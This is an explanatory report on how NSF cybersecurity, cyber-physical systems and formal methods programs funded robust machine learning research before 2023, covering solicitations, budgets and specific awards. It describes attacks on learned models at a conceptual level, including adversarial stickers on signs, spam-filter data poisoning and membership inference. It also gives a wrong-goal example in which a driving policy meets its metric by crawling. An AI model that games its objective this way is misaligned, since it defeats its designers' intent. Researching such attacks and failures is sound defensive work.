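# How NSF cybersecurity, cyber-physical systems and formal methods programs funded robust machine learning

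## The NSF programs and the three research problems they took up

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that funds basic research across the sciences, mostly in universities. It published its first call for research devoted to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023. By then, researchers had already spent years using NSF money to study machine learning systems, which are programs that get their behavior from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. They looked for ways to attack these systems, prove things about them, and keep vehicles and devices that depend on them within safe limits. Most of that money came through three programs with broader subjects. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is a cybersecurity program. Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) covers computers that control physical things, such as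 cars and medical devices. Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) supported mathematical proof about computing systems. All three programs sat wholly or partly in NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE).

### How NSF makes a grant

NSF runs no laboratories. It publishes a solicitation, a numbered document that sets out topics, budget limits, deadlines and rules, and academics respond with proposals for projects they designed. The number begins with the fiscal year, so NSF 12-503 belongs to fiscal 2012. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a program officer first checks that each proposal is complete and follows the rules, and may return it without review if it does not. The officer then looks for outside experts in the proposal's field, usually three or more according to an earlier version of the same account. These reviewers may work separately,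 meet as a panel, or do both. They judge every proposal on intellectual merit and broader impacts, roughly the quality of the research and its likely effect on society. A solicitation can add other criteria.

Reviewers advise the NSF program officer, who has some latitude in weighing their reviews and deciding whether to recommend a proposal for funding. As of 2016, NSF's *Merit Review* guidance encouraged officers to recommend high-risk projects, and most winning proposals had at least one rating below "Excellent". Under NSF's 2023 rules, reviewers should ideally have special knowledge of the subfields involved. A researcher who sent a machine learning project to a cybersecurity program could therefore expect security specialists to judge it, and had reason to write the proposal with them in mind.

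NSF rejects most proposals. Gill (2010), in *CPS*, reported from inside the program that the first CPS competition, in 2009, drew 642 proposals. Universities working together can file linked proposals for one project, so there were fewer projects than proposals. NSF funded 58 of 526 research projects, about one in nine. Small projects had the highest funding rate, about 12%, and large ones had the lowest, 7%. Each funded proposal becomes an award, and anyone can look up its number, amount, dates and abstract in NSF's online database.

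NSF issues some solicitations once, for a specific problem, and others as part of a standing program, which it runs year after year on a broad subject. The first *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* solicitation, from 2008, set a deadline of February 27, 2009 and then the last Friday of every February after that. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), writing as the agency's acting head, distinguished "investigator-driven" funding, in which scientists choose what to explore, from funding that NSF directs toward areas of special need. A standing program combines the two, since NSF picks the subject and lets researchers pick the problem.

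A program can end up funding work that its founders never had in mind. In its *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Solicitation Frequently Asked Questions*, NSF told researchers whose areas did not appear in the solicitation that their proposals were "welcome and strongly encouraged". A CPS project still had to join computing to something physical, and NSF sent purely traditional topics back to the older core programs. None of the three research themes in the 2008 solicitation named machine learning, but the first year's awards listed by Gill included a Berkeley project on learning to control synthetic and cyborg insects. SaTC was similarly permissive about method, and NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* solicitation invited every research approach from theory to experiment.

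### The three programs

NSF launched SaTC in the autumn of 2011 (CCC Blog, 2011) and took the first proposals in January 2012. SaTC replaced Trustworthy Computing, which had replaced Cyber Trust. NSF's *CISE Cross-Cutting Programs* described Trustworthy Computing as a joint effort of CISE's three divisions that covered the reliability, security, privacy and usability of computing systems. SaTC kept that technical core but also included the social science and mathematics directorates and the office for cyberinfrastructure from the start. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) and Federal Cybersecurity Strategic Plan* (Marzullo, 2012) listed education and engineering as additions for fiscal 2013. Technical proposals still went to CISE's Division of Computer and Network Systems, and for these NSF wanted systems that were better at resisting attacks and recovering from them. Machine learning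 fits easily into such a program because a spam filter or an image classifier is another component that somebody may want to break. SaTC still runs, under the name Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, and NSF's next target date for proposals is January 25, 2027.

CPS is about three years older. NSF posted the first solicitation on September 30, 2008. The program grew out of workshops, held from 2005 onward, on medical devices, aviation software, cars and industrial control. Gill also credited an earlier seed program on embedded and hybrid systems. CISE shared the leadership and the cost with NSF's Directorate for Engineering. The program responded to a complaint that computer scientists reason in discrete mathematics and engineers in continuous mathematics, so nobody had a theory covering a whole car or pacemaker. NSF argued that without such a theory it was impossible to guarantee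 safety by design, and that the fallback, extensive testing, was becoming intractable as systems grew. Safety was therefore part of the case for the program from the beginning, though it meant the safety of machines in general. By fiscal 2020, the program synopsis reproduced on the University of Akron's *Cyber-Physical Systems* page listed machine learning among the core research areas. In 2025 CPS became part of CISE's core funding, as CPS-VO's *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research* announced.

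FMitF came last, with proposals due in May 2018, and CISE ran it alone. Formal methods use mathematics and logic to specify, build and check systems, so that a designer can prove that a program meets its specification. Hardware and some kinds of software had benefited from them for years. NSF's first *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* solicitation cited two NSF workshops, from 2012 and 2015, and aimed to bring the techniques to areas that had no community using them. Every project needed at least one lead investigator from formal methods and at least one from "the field", which at first meant computer networks, cyber-human systems, operating and distributed systems, or machine learning. NSF returned proposals from any other field without review. This rule was much tighter than the one in CPS, but it favored machine learning researchers, who did not have to argue that their subject belonged.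 NSF's second *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* solicitation, with proposals due in January 2019, added systems that mix digital control with continuous physical motion. NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* (2022) opened the program to the rest of computing. NSF now lists the program's page, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, as "archived".

### The three research problems

A few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's image classifier label it a speed limit sign, even though a driver still sees a stop sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial robustness* is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs despite such changes. Its definition depends on a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A model that correctly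 labels an image x as f(x) is robust at x if f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d that the threat model allows. One common threat model allows a tiny change to every pixel. Stickers require a different one, which allows large changes within a small patch. A model that withstands the first kind of attack can still fail under the second.

*Neural network verification* means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. (A neural network is a machine learning model made of layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them.) For example, a network on board an aircraft might take in the position and speed of another plane and output one of a few pieces of advice, such as "turn left" or "turn right". Its designers want to be sure that it never outputs "turn left" when the other plane is close by on the left. Testing a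 million such encounters could still miss a failure, because distance and speed vary continuously and the failure may lie between two tests. A verifier treats all the encounters at once. In symbols, it tries to show that the network's output f(x) lies in a permitted set Y for every input x in a set X. It ends with a proof, a counterexample, or neither if it runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse.

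Verification and robustness overlap. If X contains every allowed alteration of one picture, and Y contains only the correct label, then proving that every input in X gives an output in Y also proves robustness at that picture. The proof applies only to the chosen X and Y. By 2023 NSF was warning that verifying safety guarantees for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible".

The third problem is *assured control* of a system with a learning-enabled component, a part whose behavior came from data. Assured control requires a guarantee that, under stated assumptions, the system stays within safe limits. Suppose a car follows another vehicle using a learned driving policy, a function that takes sensor readings and returns an amount of braking or acceleration. The guarantee is that the gap between them never falls below some minimum. A proof about the policy alone is not enough,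 because each action changes the next set of readings, and an error too small to matter at one moment can build up over the following seconds. If s is the current situation, a the action the policy chooses and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a sudden stop ahead, then the next situation is some function g(s, a, w). The guarantee has to hold at every step for every disturbance within the assumed bounds, but it does not cover cases where the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the designers assumed.

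Robustness roughly corresponds to SaTC, verification to FMitF and control to CPS. The programs overlap, however, and a project on a self-driving car under attack could reasonably have gone to either of the two older ones, SaTC or CPS.

### Accident, attack and wrong goal

A learned system can fail badly for three different reasons, and much of the later argument over NSF's record depends on distinguishing them. In an *accidental failure*, the same car's classifier misreads a stop sign half covered in snow because the training data held nothing similar. In a *failure under attack*, someone has studied the classifier and placed stickers on the sign where they interfere with it most. In a *failure from a wrong goal*, nothing malfunctions. The engineers scored the driving policy on the gap it kept from the car ahead, and training produced a policy that keeps a large gap by driving at walking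 pace on the highway.

In its 2023 solicitation, the first it dedicated to AI safety, NSF said developers must prevent both accidental failures and pursuit of the wrong goal. It mentioned prediction errors and crashes, unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". It excluded research whose main purpose was defending systems against attackers, the setting in which adversarial robustness is usually studied.

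The importance of that exclusion is debatable. A guarantee that covers every small change to an image covers the changes that dirt and bad light produce as well as those an attacker would choose, provided that they fall within the same bounds. Work on attacks can therefore help prevent accidents too. The wrong-goal case is harder to address through work on any of the three problems. A proof shows that a system meets its specification, and the crawling car already meets the specification its engineers wrote, but they specified the wrong goal.

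The "before" period ends on February 27, 2023, when NSF posted the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems solicitation (NSF 23-562) in partnership with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It was the first NSF solicitation whose stated purpose was the safety of AI systems. Unlike the three standing programs, it had only two deadlines, and NSF's page for it, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now marked "archived".

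### What the evidence can show

Solicitations are the easiest evidence to find, and they establish what NSF asked for and when. They are a poor guide to what it funded because, as noted above, researchers could submit proposals to a standing program on topics that no solicitation named. The award records show what NSF funded, with the amount, dates, program and abstract for each award. But an abstract describes a plan and is written for a particular program's readers. The abstract for a project on fooling image classifiers may use only the language of security, so searching abstracts for the word "safety" will miss some relevant work and return many projects on bridges and chemical plants.

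Results are in the published papers. NSF requires researchers to acknowledge its support, usually by award number, so a proof or experiment can be traced to a grant. But researchers often acknowledge several funders in one paper without specifying who paid for what. Counts of grants or papers can give a sense of scale that individual cases cannot, but someone must first decide which work is safety-relevant, meaning that it bears on whether AI systems fail dangerously, whatever the researchers called it. Two careful people can decide this differently and get very different totals.

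The hardest thing to establish is additionality, the share of the results that would not have come about, or not as soon, without NSF. The natural test would be to compare researchers who won awards with similar applicants who did not, but NSF does not publish declined proposals. In the 2009 CPS competition it declined 468 of the 526 proposed research projects, and there is no simple way to find out how many of those went ahead with other funding.

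## What the calls for proposals asked for

Cybersecurity researchers can use machine learning as a tool, for example by training a program to recognize malicious software. They can also study how to protect the trained program itself, for example from a criminal who alters a malicious file until the program classifies it as harmless. From 2015 to 2018, the SaTC solicitations treated machine learning as a tool, when they mentioned it at all. In fiscal 2019, with NSF 19-603, the agency began asking for research on attacks against the models themselves.

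FMitF named machine learning as one of its fields from its first competition in 2018. CPS began including it sometime between the 2008 solicitation and fiscal 2020, though the change is harder to date. SaTC has the clearest record because NSF rewrote its solicitation nearly every year and, from 2016 to 2024, described each research topic in its own paragraph.

### Machine learning as a tool, 2015 to 2018

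NSF solicitation 15-575, for proposals due in late 2015, invited work on theories, algorithms, hardware, software, "big data analytics" and other subjects, but did not mention machine learning. In its account of cybersecurity, the only thing it described as learning was the attacker, an "intelligent adversary, whether human or software" that adapts to overpower existing defenses. The most detailed technical passage was about computer chips, particularly malicious circuits that someone might slip into a design before or during manufacture. NSF also asked applicants to pick a topic from a list of 24, which helped program officers choose a review panel. The topic closest to machine learning was "Data science", which was listed without explanation.

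A year later, in solicitation 16-580, NSF replaced the labels with descriptions. Machine learning now appeared by name in the paragraph on data analytics, as one of several methods for "the detection of adversarial and harmful behavior". The learned model was meant to detect people or programs attacking a system.

NSF dropped even that mention in solicitation 17-576, where it rewrote the data science paragraph around "data analytics techniques" for assessing and predicting how systems and people behave. The following year's solicitation, NSF 18-572, kept nearly the same wording. The words "machine learning" do not appear in the topic descriptions of either document. NSF called the 2017 changes to its program description minor, so it was most likely editing for brevity. Nothing in the new text discouraged the work, but a reader of the 2018 solicitation could not have told whether NSF wanted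 research on fooling image classifiers.

### Openings and obstacles in the older wording

The topic lists were never exhaustive. From 2016 on, NSF introduced them with the phrase "include, but are not limited to". Some of the listed topics came close to describing attacks on learned models, but did not use that term.

One topic was intrusion detection, which NSF defined in 2016 as detecting malicious attacks on "systems, networks, datasets, algorithms, software, sensors" and other critical elements. Read literally, this definition covers attacks that corrupt a model's training data. But the topic is an awkward fit for robustness research, much of which tries to build models that give the right answer even when an attack goes undetected.

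Biometrics was a better fit for robust machine learning, because systems that recognize people by their faces or voices commonly rely on learned models. In 2018 NSF required that biometric authentication methods show "strong security guarantees" and that researchers evaluate them against "properly defined attack models". For a face recognizer, these requirements are close to requiring adversarial robustness.

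NSF expected threat models throughout the program. In 2015 it asked for a "clear and concise description" of one, and in later versions it repeated the request where appropriate. This could lead researchers who used machine learning as a tool to study attacks on it. Suppose an applicant proposed a learned malware detector and described an attacker who could test files against it and adjust them. The project then had to deal with adversarial examples, even if its title did not mention them.

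The solicitations also created obstacles for machine learning research, and the 2018 one had the most. NSF now required every proposal to include one to three keywords from a fixed list of 21 and to justify them in a separate section on the project's relevance to SaTC. It returned any proposal that lacked keywords without reading it. The keywords mattered because NSF grouped related proposals into panels and chose panelists for their expertise in the panel's topic. Machine learning was not on the list, so a team working on adversarial examples could choose "Data Science", or perhaps "Intrusion Detection", and its reviewers might then be experts in a different field.

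That solicitation also cut the number of core research proposals a person could join from two a year to one. A professor with one slot had to choose between a subject on NSF's list and one that wasn't, and some may have chosen the listed subject because it seemed safer. In 2019 NSF restored the limit of two, in the same document that added attacks on models to the list.

Another obstacle was that much of the early work on adversarial examples consists of attacks, and since 2016 NSF had discouraged research "focused primarily" on offensive techniques that could harm existing computing infrastructure. Fooling a classifier in a laboratory does no such harm, but a plan to break a commercial service in use would have needed more explanation. From 2018 NSF also discouraged proposals about "a sole vulnerability or device" that offered no wider lesson, and it favored principles with predictive value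 across different areas of security. A theory of why networks are so easy to fool might have met that standard, but another trick for fooling a single network would not have.

NSF funded research on attacks against learned models before any SaTC solicitation named the subject, so reviewers evidently did not require a solicitation to mention it. The wording added in 2019 mattered because applicants no longer had to argue that the subject belonged in the program.

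### What NSF added in 2019

In solicitation 19-603, NSF renamed the data science topic "Data Science, Machine Learning (ML), and Artificial Intelligence (AI)". It still asked first for better tools to "predict, detect, and mitigate security and privacy risks". It then extended the topic to the "robustness and risks of the methods themselves" and grouped the threats by the stage of a model's life at which they occur.

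NSF's example of a threat at the training stage was data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from. A spammer who can report messages as legitimate may teach a filter to let similar ones through. The example for the deployment stage was "adversarial instances", another name for adversarial examples. NSF also listed threats in reuse but gave no example. A company that adapts a model somebody else trained, for instance, could inherit a weakness that the original developer or an intruder left in it.

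Privacy took up as much of the paragraph as robustness did. NSF named model inversion (working backward from a model to its structure or the data behind it), attribute inference (deducing a private fact about a person), and the re-identification of people in supposedly anonymous data. These risks matter greatly to a hospital, for example, but they have less to do with whether an AI system fails dangerously, so counting every award under this heading as safety research overstates the total.

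NSF also asked for "forensic and formal methods" to analyze, audit and verify the security and privacy of models, datasets, algorithms and "individual classification decisions". Verifying an individual decision against small changes to the input is the same problem as proving that a classifier is robust on a single image, so by 2019 a researcher could have proposed work on that problem to SaTC as well as to FMitF.

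In the same paragraph, NSF asked whether making models more transparent and explainable would also make them easier to exploit, since an explanation of how a fraud detector makes decisions can help a fraudster. It also asked about fairness and bias, particularly bias that leaves some users with weaker security or privacy than others.

In 2019, NSF mentioned machine learning under three more of the sixteen topics. The cryptography topic included learning from datasets that several parties hold separately. The privacy topic listed machine learning applications as a source of problems, and the social science topic listed machine learning as a method for studying behavior. The formal methods and cyber-physical topics did not mention learned models, and still did not in 2024. The formal methods paragraph continued to cover cryptography, security protocols and software, and the cyber-physical paragraph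 continued to cover sensing, computation and control. An applicant who wanted to protect a learned driving policy from attack could cite both the machine learning and the cyber-physical paragraphs, but no single topic described the project.

### Revisions in 2021 and 2024

NSF posted solicitation 22-517 on October 22, 2021, and it was the SaTC call in force when the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems solicitation appeared in February 2023. The call still covered threats in training, deployment and reuse but no longer gave examples, perhaps because its intended readers no longer needed them. NSF added membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It used the broader phrase "AI components" instead of listing models, datasets and individual decisions to verify. It also dropped the question about whether explanations help attackers and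 asked more generally about transparency, interpretability, fairness and bias.

The change to the rule on threat models may matter more. In 2019 NSF had wanted a threat model "if appropriate". Now every core proposal had to describe either a threat model or a "specific risk" to privacy, security or trustworthy cyberspace. Because a risk does not need an attacker, a generous reading is that this made room for projects on models that fail by accident and bring down a secure system. A stricter reading is that it only accommodated privacy researchers, who often study careless data handling and have no attacker to describe. The examples under machine learning favor the stricter reading, because nearly all of them concern attacks or leaks of private information.

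Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, first appeared in solicitation 24-504. In one sentence added to the machine learning paragraph, NSF asked about using such systems to improve security, the risks they pose to security, and their own security. The wording had changed slowly between 2016 and 2019, but this addition covered all three topics at once. NSF had already published its dedicated safety call by then, so the sentence is not evidence about the earlier period.

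None of these versions of the SaTC call mentions failures caused by giving a system the wrong objective. The machine learning paragraph in the 2024 version covers attackers, privacy, fairness and auditing AI components for security. Any researchers who used SaTC money to study mistaken objectives chose that topic themselves.

### Work without an attacker

FMitF and CPS did not focus on adversaries in the same way. FMitF's early solicitations invited researchers to verify machine learning systems for safety, correctness and fairness. All three can fail without an attack, so a proof that an aircraft's neural network never gives a particular piece of bad advice fit the program even if it involved no attacker. Safety had been part of the rationale for CPS from the start. A learned controller that had to keep a car within safe limits in bad weather fit CPS well once the program had embraced machine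 learning, and arguably fit before then.

SaTC also accepted work on physical systems, but in 2015 NSF told applicants with such projects to be specific about the "sophistication, intelligence, and resources" of the adversaries they expected. Two teams studying the same braking system could thus apply to different programs if one was concerned with ice and the other with sabotage.

NSF came to treat attacks and accidents as separate funding subjects, even though the mathematics of robustness often applies to both. *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, solicitation 25-515, advised researchers whose main contribution concerned reliability or resilience, without "malicious or deceptive threats", to consider CISE's core programs, FMitF or CPS. It gave similar advice to researchers for whom security was only a small part of the project. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call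 had already excluded research mainly about defense against attackers.

### The money on offer

In each solicitation, NSF estimates how much it will spend in a year and how many awards it will make, subject to available funds. The table lists these estimates for each version of the SaTC solicitation, along with its text on machine learning.

| Solicitation | Expected funding per year | Expected awards | Machine learning in the research topics |
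|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 15-575 | up to $68.3 million | 85 | Not mentioned |
| NSF 16-580 | $68.3 million | 88 | A tool for detecting harmful behavior |
| NSF 17-576 | $68 million | 87 | Not mentioned |
| NSF 18-572 | $68 million | 93 | Not mentioned |
| NSF 19-603 | $53 million, plus $15 million for Frontier awards | 73, besides Frontier awards | A target of attack, as well as a tool |
| NSF 22-517 | $69 million | 90 | As in 2019, with membership inference added |
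| NSF 24-504 | $69 million | 90 | As in 2021, with generative AI added |
| NSF 25-515 | $60 million | 75 | AI shares one of five broad topics with cybersecurity |

The drop in the 2019 figure is mostly bookkeeping. Frontier awards are SaTC's largest grants, set at $5 million to $10 million each in the 2017 solicitation. NSF ran no Frontier competition in fiscal 2019, then moved it into a separate solicitation with $15 million. That sum and the 2019 figure add up to $68 million, the same as the year before. NSF had added a subject to the program without adding money, so projects on attacking and defending models competed with cryptography, hardware and network security for an unchanged budget. The 2024 estimate of 90 awards is probably left over from the previous version, since NSF's numbers for each type of award add up to only 75.

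These totals set an upper limit on the money for machine learning security but don't show how much was spent on it. NSF forecast its awards by size and type, such as small, medium or education, and set nothing aside for any research topic. For fiscal years 2016 to 2019, it advertised about $273 million for SaTC under solicitations that never named attacks on models. The share that went to research on such attacks could have been anywhere from negligible to substantial, and can be determined only from the awards themselves.

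For most of the period, a small SaTC project could receive up to $500,000 over three years, and a medium one up to $1.2 million over four. NSF raised the cap for small projects to $600,000 in 2021. It considered the small size suitable for one or two investigators with at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. A small award was enough to develop and publish an attack or a proof technique, but not to train very large models. A group of universities that wanted to build a research center for robust machine learning needed a Frontier award, and in fiscal 2018 NSF expected to make only one or two of those across all of cybersecurity.

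FMitF offered about $10 million a round, roughly a seventh as much as SaTC. But machine learning had a larger place in FMitF, as one of four named fields at first and later one of five. FMitF could therefore plausibly have supported as much work on verifying neural networks as SaTC did.

### The programs in late 2026

SaTC is the only one of the three programs that still takes proposals under its own solicitation, since CPS is now part of CISE's core funding and FMitF is archived. Both changes came after December 6, 2024, when NSF posted the SaTC 2.0 advice that named CPS and FMitF among three options for reliability research. A researcher who wants to prove a property of a neural network, without considering an attacker, now has fewer programs to choose from than in 2018.

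NSF has also replaced SaTC's sixteen research topics with five broad ones, including "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence". It tied the program to the national plan for AI research, citing the plan's statement that AI needs to be applied in a "trustworthy and safe manner". The SaTC solicitations of 2015 to 2024 had cited federal plans for cybersecurity and privacy but not the one for AI. NSF also said it preferred methods that withstand "strong, adaptive attackers". This is a demanding standard for defenses of learned models because an adaptive attacker studies the defense before trying to defeat it.

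The Directorate for Engineering, a partner in SaTC since fiscal 2013, is missing from the new solicitation, which may explain part of the drop from $69 million to $60 million. NSF merged small and medium projects into one category capped at $1.2 million and dropped the separate awards for moving finished research into practical use. It also created "seedling" grants of up to $300,000 for special topics that it announces separately. These grants could let NSF respond to a new kind of AI system without rewriting the solicitation.

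As of October 5, 2026, NSF advertised $60 million for SaTC, the same amount as when it launched the new version almost two years earlier.

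## What the award records show

Researchers at Berkeley were using NSF money to attack learned models before SaTC, CPS or FMitF existed, and before deep learning (neural networks with many layers) came to dominate machine learning in the 2010s. The money came through the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology (TRUST), a computer security center that S. Shankar Sastry led from the University of California, Berkeley, with partners at Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, Vanderbilt and San Jose State. According to Grantome, which republishes federal grant records, NSF gave TRUST $37,315,095 between June 2005 and October 2015.

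In their abstract, the TRUST researchers promised work in eleven areas, from applied cryptography and network security to digital forensics and public policy, but not in machine learning. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controls 1% of the messages a spam filter learns from can make the filter useless, and they credited TRUST with supporting the work. The ten-year center grant evidently left its members room to take up subjects outside the proposal.

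The $37 million does not show how much NSF spent on robust machine learning, since most of it must have gone to the eleven areas in the abstract. NSF was not the only funder. Nelson and colleagues listed the Air Force and fifteen companies and other organizations, including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, as supporters of TRUST. They also thanked the state of California, Siemens, and a test facility partly funded by Homeland Security.

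### SaTC awards before the 2019 wording

In September 2016, a University of Virginia team began a three-year SaTC project on classifiers that face adversaries. Yanjun Qi led it with Dave Evans and West Weimer. NSF gave the project $494,884, just under the $500,000 cap for a small project. The university's *Automatic Techniques for Evaluating and Hardening Machine Learning Classifiers* page lists it as award CNS-1619098.

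The team planned to measure how robust a classifier is by simulating the attacker with an evolutionary method. This method makes many altered versions of an input, such as a malicious file, keeps the ones that come closest to fooling the classifier, and alters those again. The team also planned to harden classifiers, partly by adding randomness so that an attacker could not predict their behavior, and partly by letting attacker and classifier evolve against each other.

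The first two digits of an award number normally give the fiscal year in which NSF received the proposal. The Virginia proposal therefore arrived in fiscal 2016, which points to solicitation 15-575, the one that did not mention machine learning. The proposal's full title begins with "TWC: Small". TWC stands for Trustworthy Computing, SaTC's predecessor, whose name NSF kept using for a while as a label within SaTC. The same label appears in CPS-VO's *Project Highlight Slides* on a project Yinzhi Cao led on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. Unlearning can repair a model after someone has poisoned its training data.

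By 2018 there were several such awards. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a small project that August, which was due to run until July 2021, according to CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* page. Carnegie Mellon began a medium-sized one in September. Its researchers wrote in the abstract, on CPS-VO's *Using machine learning to build more resilient and transparent computer systems* page, that it is hard to understand how and why many learning algorithms reach their answers. In *A Framework for Enhancing the Resilience of Cyber Attack Classification and Clustering*, Shouhuai Xu described award 1814825, on measuring how easily attackers can evade the models that sort cyberattacks into types. In Penn State's *Attack-Agnostic Defenses against Adversarial Inputs in Learning Systems*, Ting Wang aimed to develop a defense that works without knowing which attack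 is coming.

In SaTC, NSF funded research on the robustness of learned models before it asked for such research in a solicitation. The request came in 2019, when NSF rewrote the data science topic. The Virginia project had started about three years earlier, and the 2018 awards also predate the request.

The reason the wording followed is less certain, because the dates fit two explanations. Program officers may have added the subject because they noticed it in the proposals they were getting. But adversarial examples had also become a busy research area in these years, and NSF might have added the topic even if it had funded no work on it.

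### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

The biggest SaTC award on attacks against models also predates the wording. In October 2018, NSF (2018) announced the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which Patrick McDaniel led from Penn State. The other members were Stanford, Virginia, Berkeley, UC San Diego and Wisconsin-Madison. The five-year grant was $9.98 million according to Penn State, and NSF rounded it to $10 million. It was a Frontier award, SaTC's largest type. In the *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace* chapter of its fiscal 2018 budget request, NSF had promised a call for Frontier projects on "grand challenge research areas".

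The abstract of the lead award describes the center's three lines of work. The first concerned inputs that fool a trained model. The researchers wanted to measure robustness with mathematical rigor and to learn what resources attacks require and where they stop working. The second concerned attacks on training data. The third covered people who use generative models to make fake content and people who steal a model by querying it and copying its answers.

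The first two lines are clearly robustness research. The third is more about misuse and theft. The solicitations lagged here too, since generative AI did not appear in SaTC's call until solicitation 24-504, about five years after the center opened.

McDaniel argued that there was still time to work out the theory before machine learning spread through critical systems. NSF chose this subject for that year's Frontier award in cybersecurity.

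How large a part of SaTC was it? NSF put that year's portfolio at $78.2 million and more than 225 new projects. The center was therefore one project in 225, or less than half a percent of them, with

$9.98 million / $78.2 million = 12.8% of the money.

That comparison is fair only if the $78.2 million counts each grant's full value over several years, which it probably does. Without the center, the average project comes to about $300,000. A small SaTC project at its cap of $500,000 over three years would receive only about $167,000 a year, so $300,000 is too high to be the average yearly installment in a program with so many small grants.

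The 13% figure still overstates the center's size in any one year. The center cost about $2 million a year over five years, roughly 3% of the $68 million that NSF expected SaTC to spend annually.

The center's funding is also easy to miscount. NSF splits a large collaboration into separate awards, one for each university, and the record for the lead award, at Penn State, shows only $2,954,421, about 30% of the total. Award 2343611 at Wisconsin, for $3,366,846, has the same abstract and appears to be the lead award after it moved universities, so adding the two amounts may count some money twice. The entry for NSF's *End-to-end trustworthiness of machine-learning systems* gives September 2026 as the end date, two years later than first planned. It lists the solicitation as NSF 17-576, which did not mention machine learning.

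Later Frontier awards covered other topics. NSF (2020) put $20 million into two projects, on smart homes and on data sharing. In SaTC's tenth year, NSF spent $25.4 million on three more, on the software supply chain, the security of marginalized groups, and confidential computing in the cloud. The confidential computing project included training models on private data, but none of the five was about attacks that make a model give wrong answers. By then SaTC had made over 3,800 awards, so even a few dozen projects on robust machine learning would be about 1% of the total.

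### Learned controllers in the CPS program

The CPS program made its large awards to teams that mostly came from control theory, and machine learning was one part of their work. NSF announced two of these awards, worth $13 million together, in the 2013 release *National Science Foundation Announces Projects to Expand the Frontiers of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

The larger, Foundations of Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems (FORCES), received $9 million over five years. Sastry, who had led TRUST, also led FORCES, with teams at Berkeley, MIT, Vanderbilt and Michigan. They wanted to keep power grids and transport networks running through natural disasters and attacks by combining control methods with economic incentives, such as rewards for good driving. The abstract on CPS-VO's *Foundations of Resilient CybEr-Physical Systems (FORCES)* page includes "learning and control algorithms" that account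 for how people act. Learning was only a small part of FORCES, so counting all $9 million as research on safe machine learning would overstate the funding. Berkeley's share, award 1239166, was $3.6 million.

Jessy Grizzle of Michigan led the other project, which received $4 million over four years to generate control software that is correct by design. Grizzle said safety was the most important aspect, since the software would make steering and braking decisions. As NSF described it, the project had no learned component, so it belongs to the history of safe control and a strict count of machine learning awards should exclude it.

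VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems) came closer to the subject. Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley led it, and Sastry and Claire Tomlin, both from FORCES, took part. TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016) gives the total as $4.6 million over five years. Berkeley received $3.59 million of this under award 1545126. The team studied cars and drones that share control with a person, where the machine had to learn from or about its operator, among other things. As with FORCES, the grant's end date differs between copies of the record. It is August 2021 on Seshia's *VeHICaL* page (2018) and August 2022 on Grantome. NSF often lets a team finish late, so a grant's dates are a rough guide to when the research happened.

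Smaller awards addressed learned controllers directly. Yasser Shoukry's *Decision Procedures for High-Assurance AI-controlled CPS* describes award 2002405 at UC Irvine, which was meant to produce tools that analyze a neural network controller automatically and design one that is correct from the start. CPS-VO's *Verified AI in Cyber-Physical Systems through Input Quantization* page describes Stanley Bak's award 2237229 at Stony Brook, which runs from August 2023 to July 2028. The project aims to replace the AI component with an approximation that performs about as well but is easier to verify.

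Both are CAREER awards, NSF's grants for early-career faculty, so they did not come through the CPS solicitation. Bak's award started after NSF's first dedicated AI safety call, but its number begins with 22, which means the proposal was submitted in fiscal year 2022, before the call.

It is harder to tell whether CPS awards covered machine learning before the program's wording mentioned it. The VeHICaL proposal, from fiscal 2015, had "learning" in its title. If the program's wording already included machine learning by then, Seshia's team was doing what NSF had asked for.

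### Verification inside and outside FMitF

FMitF is the simplest case. It had named machine learning from its first competition, so its awards on neural networks followed the wording.

One FMitF grant went to Tevfik Bultan and Yufei Ding for "Scalable and Quantitative Verification for Neural Network Analysis and Design". Most verifiers return a yes or a no, but quantitative verification aims for a number, such as the fraction of allowed inputs on which the network goes wrong. A designer can learn much more from that number about a network that is nearly safe. The grant was $750,000 over four years, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Bultan and Ding* (2021). NSF set those same limits for an FMitF research project, so the team seems to have asked for as much as it could.

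Kaidi Xu of Drexel University and Ren Wang of the Illinois Institute of Technology held a pair of FMitF awards, 2319242 and 2319243, on neural networks for power grids. In a poster for the program's 2024 meeting, Xu and Wang (2024) proposed building the physical laws of the grid into the verifier, so that it would check the network against how electricity flows. They also planned to train networks to be easier to verify and to give them the layout of the grid.

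The FMitF deadline was February 15, 2023, and NSF posted its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call twelve days later. The grid project was therefore proposed before that call, although NSF funded it afterward.

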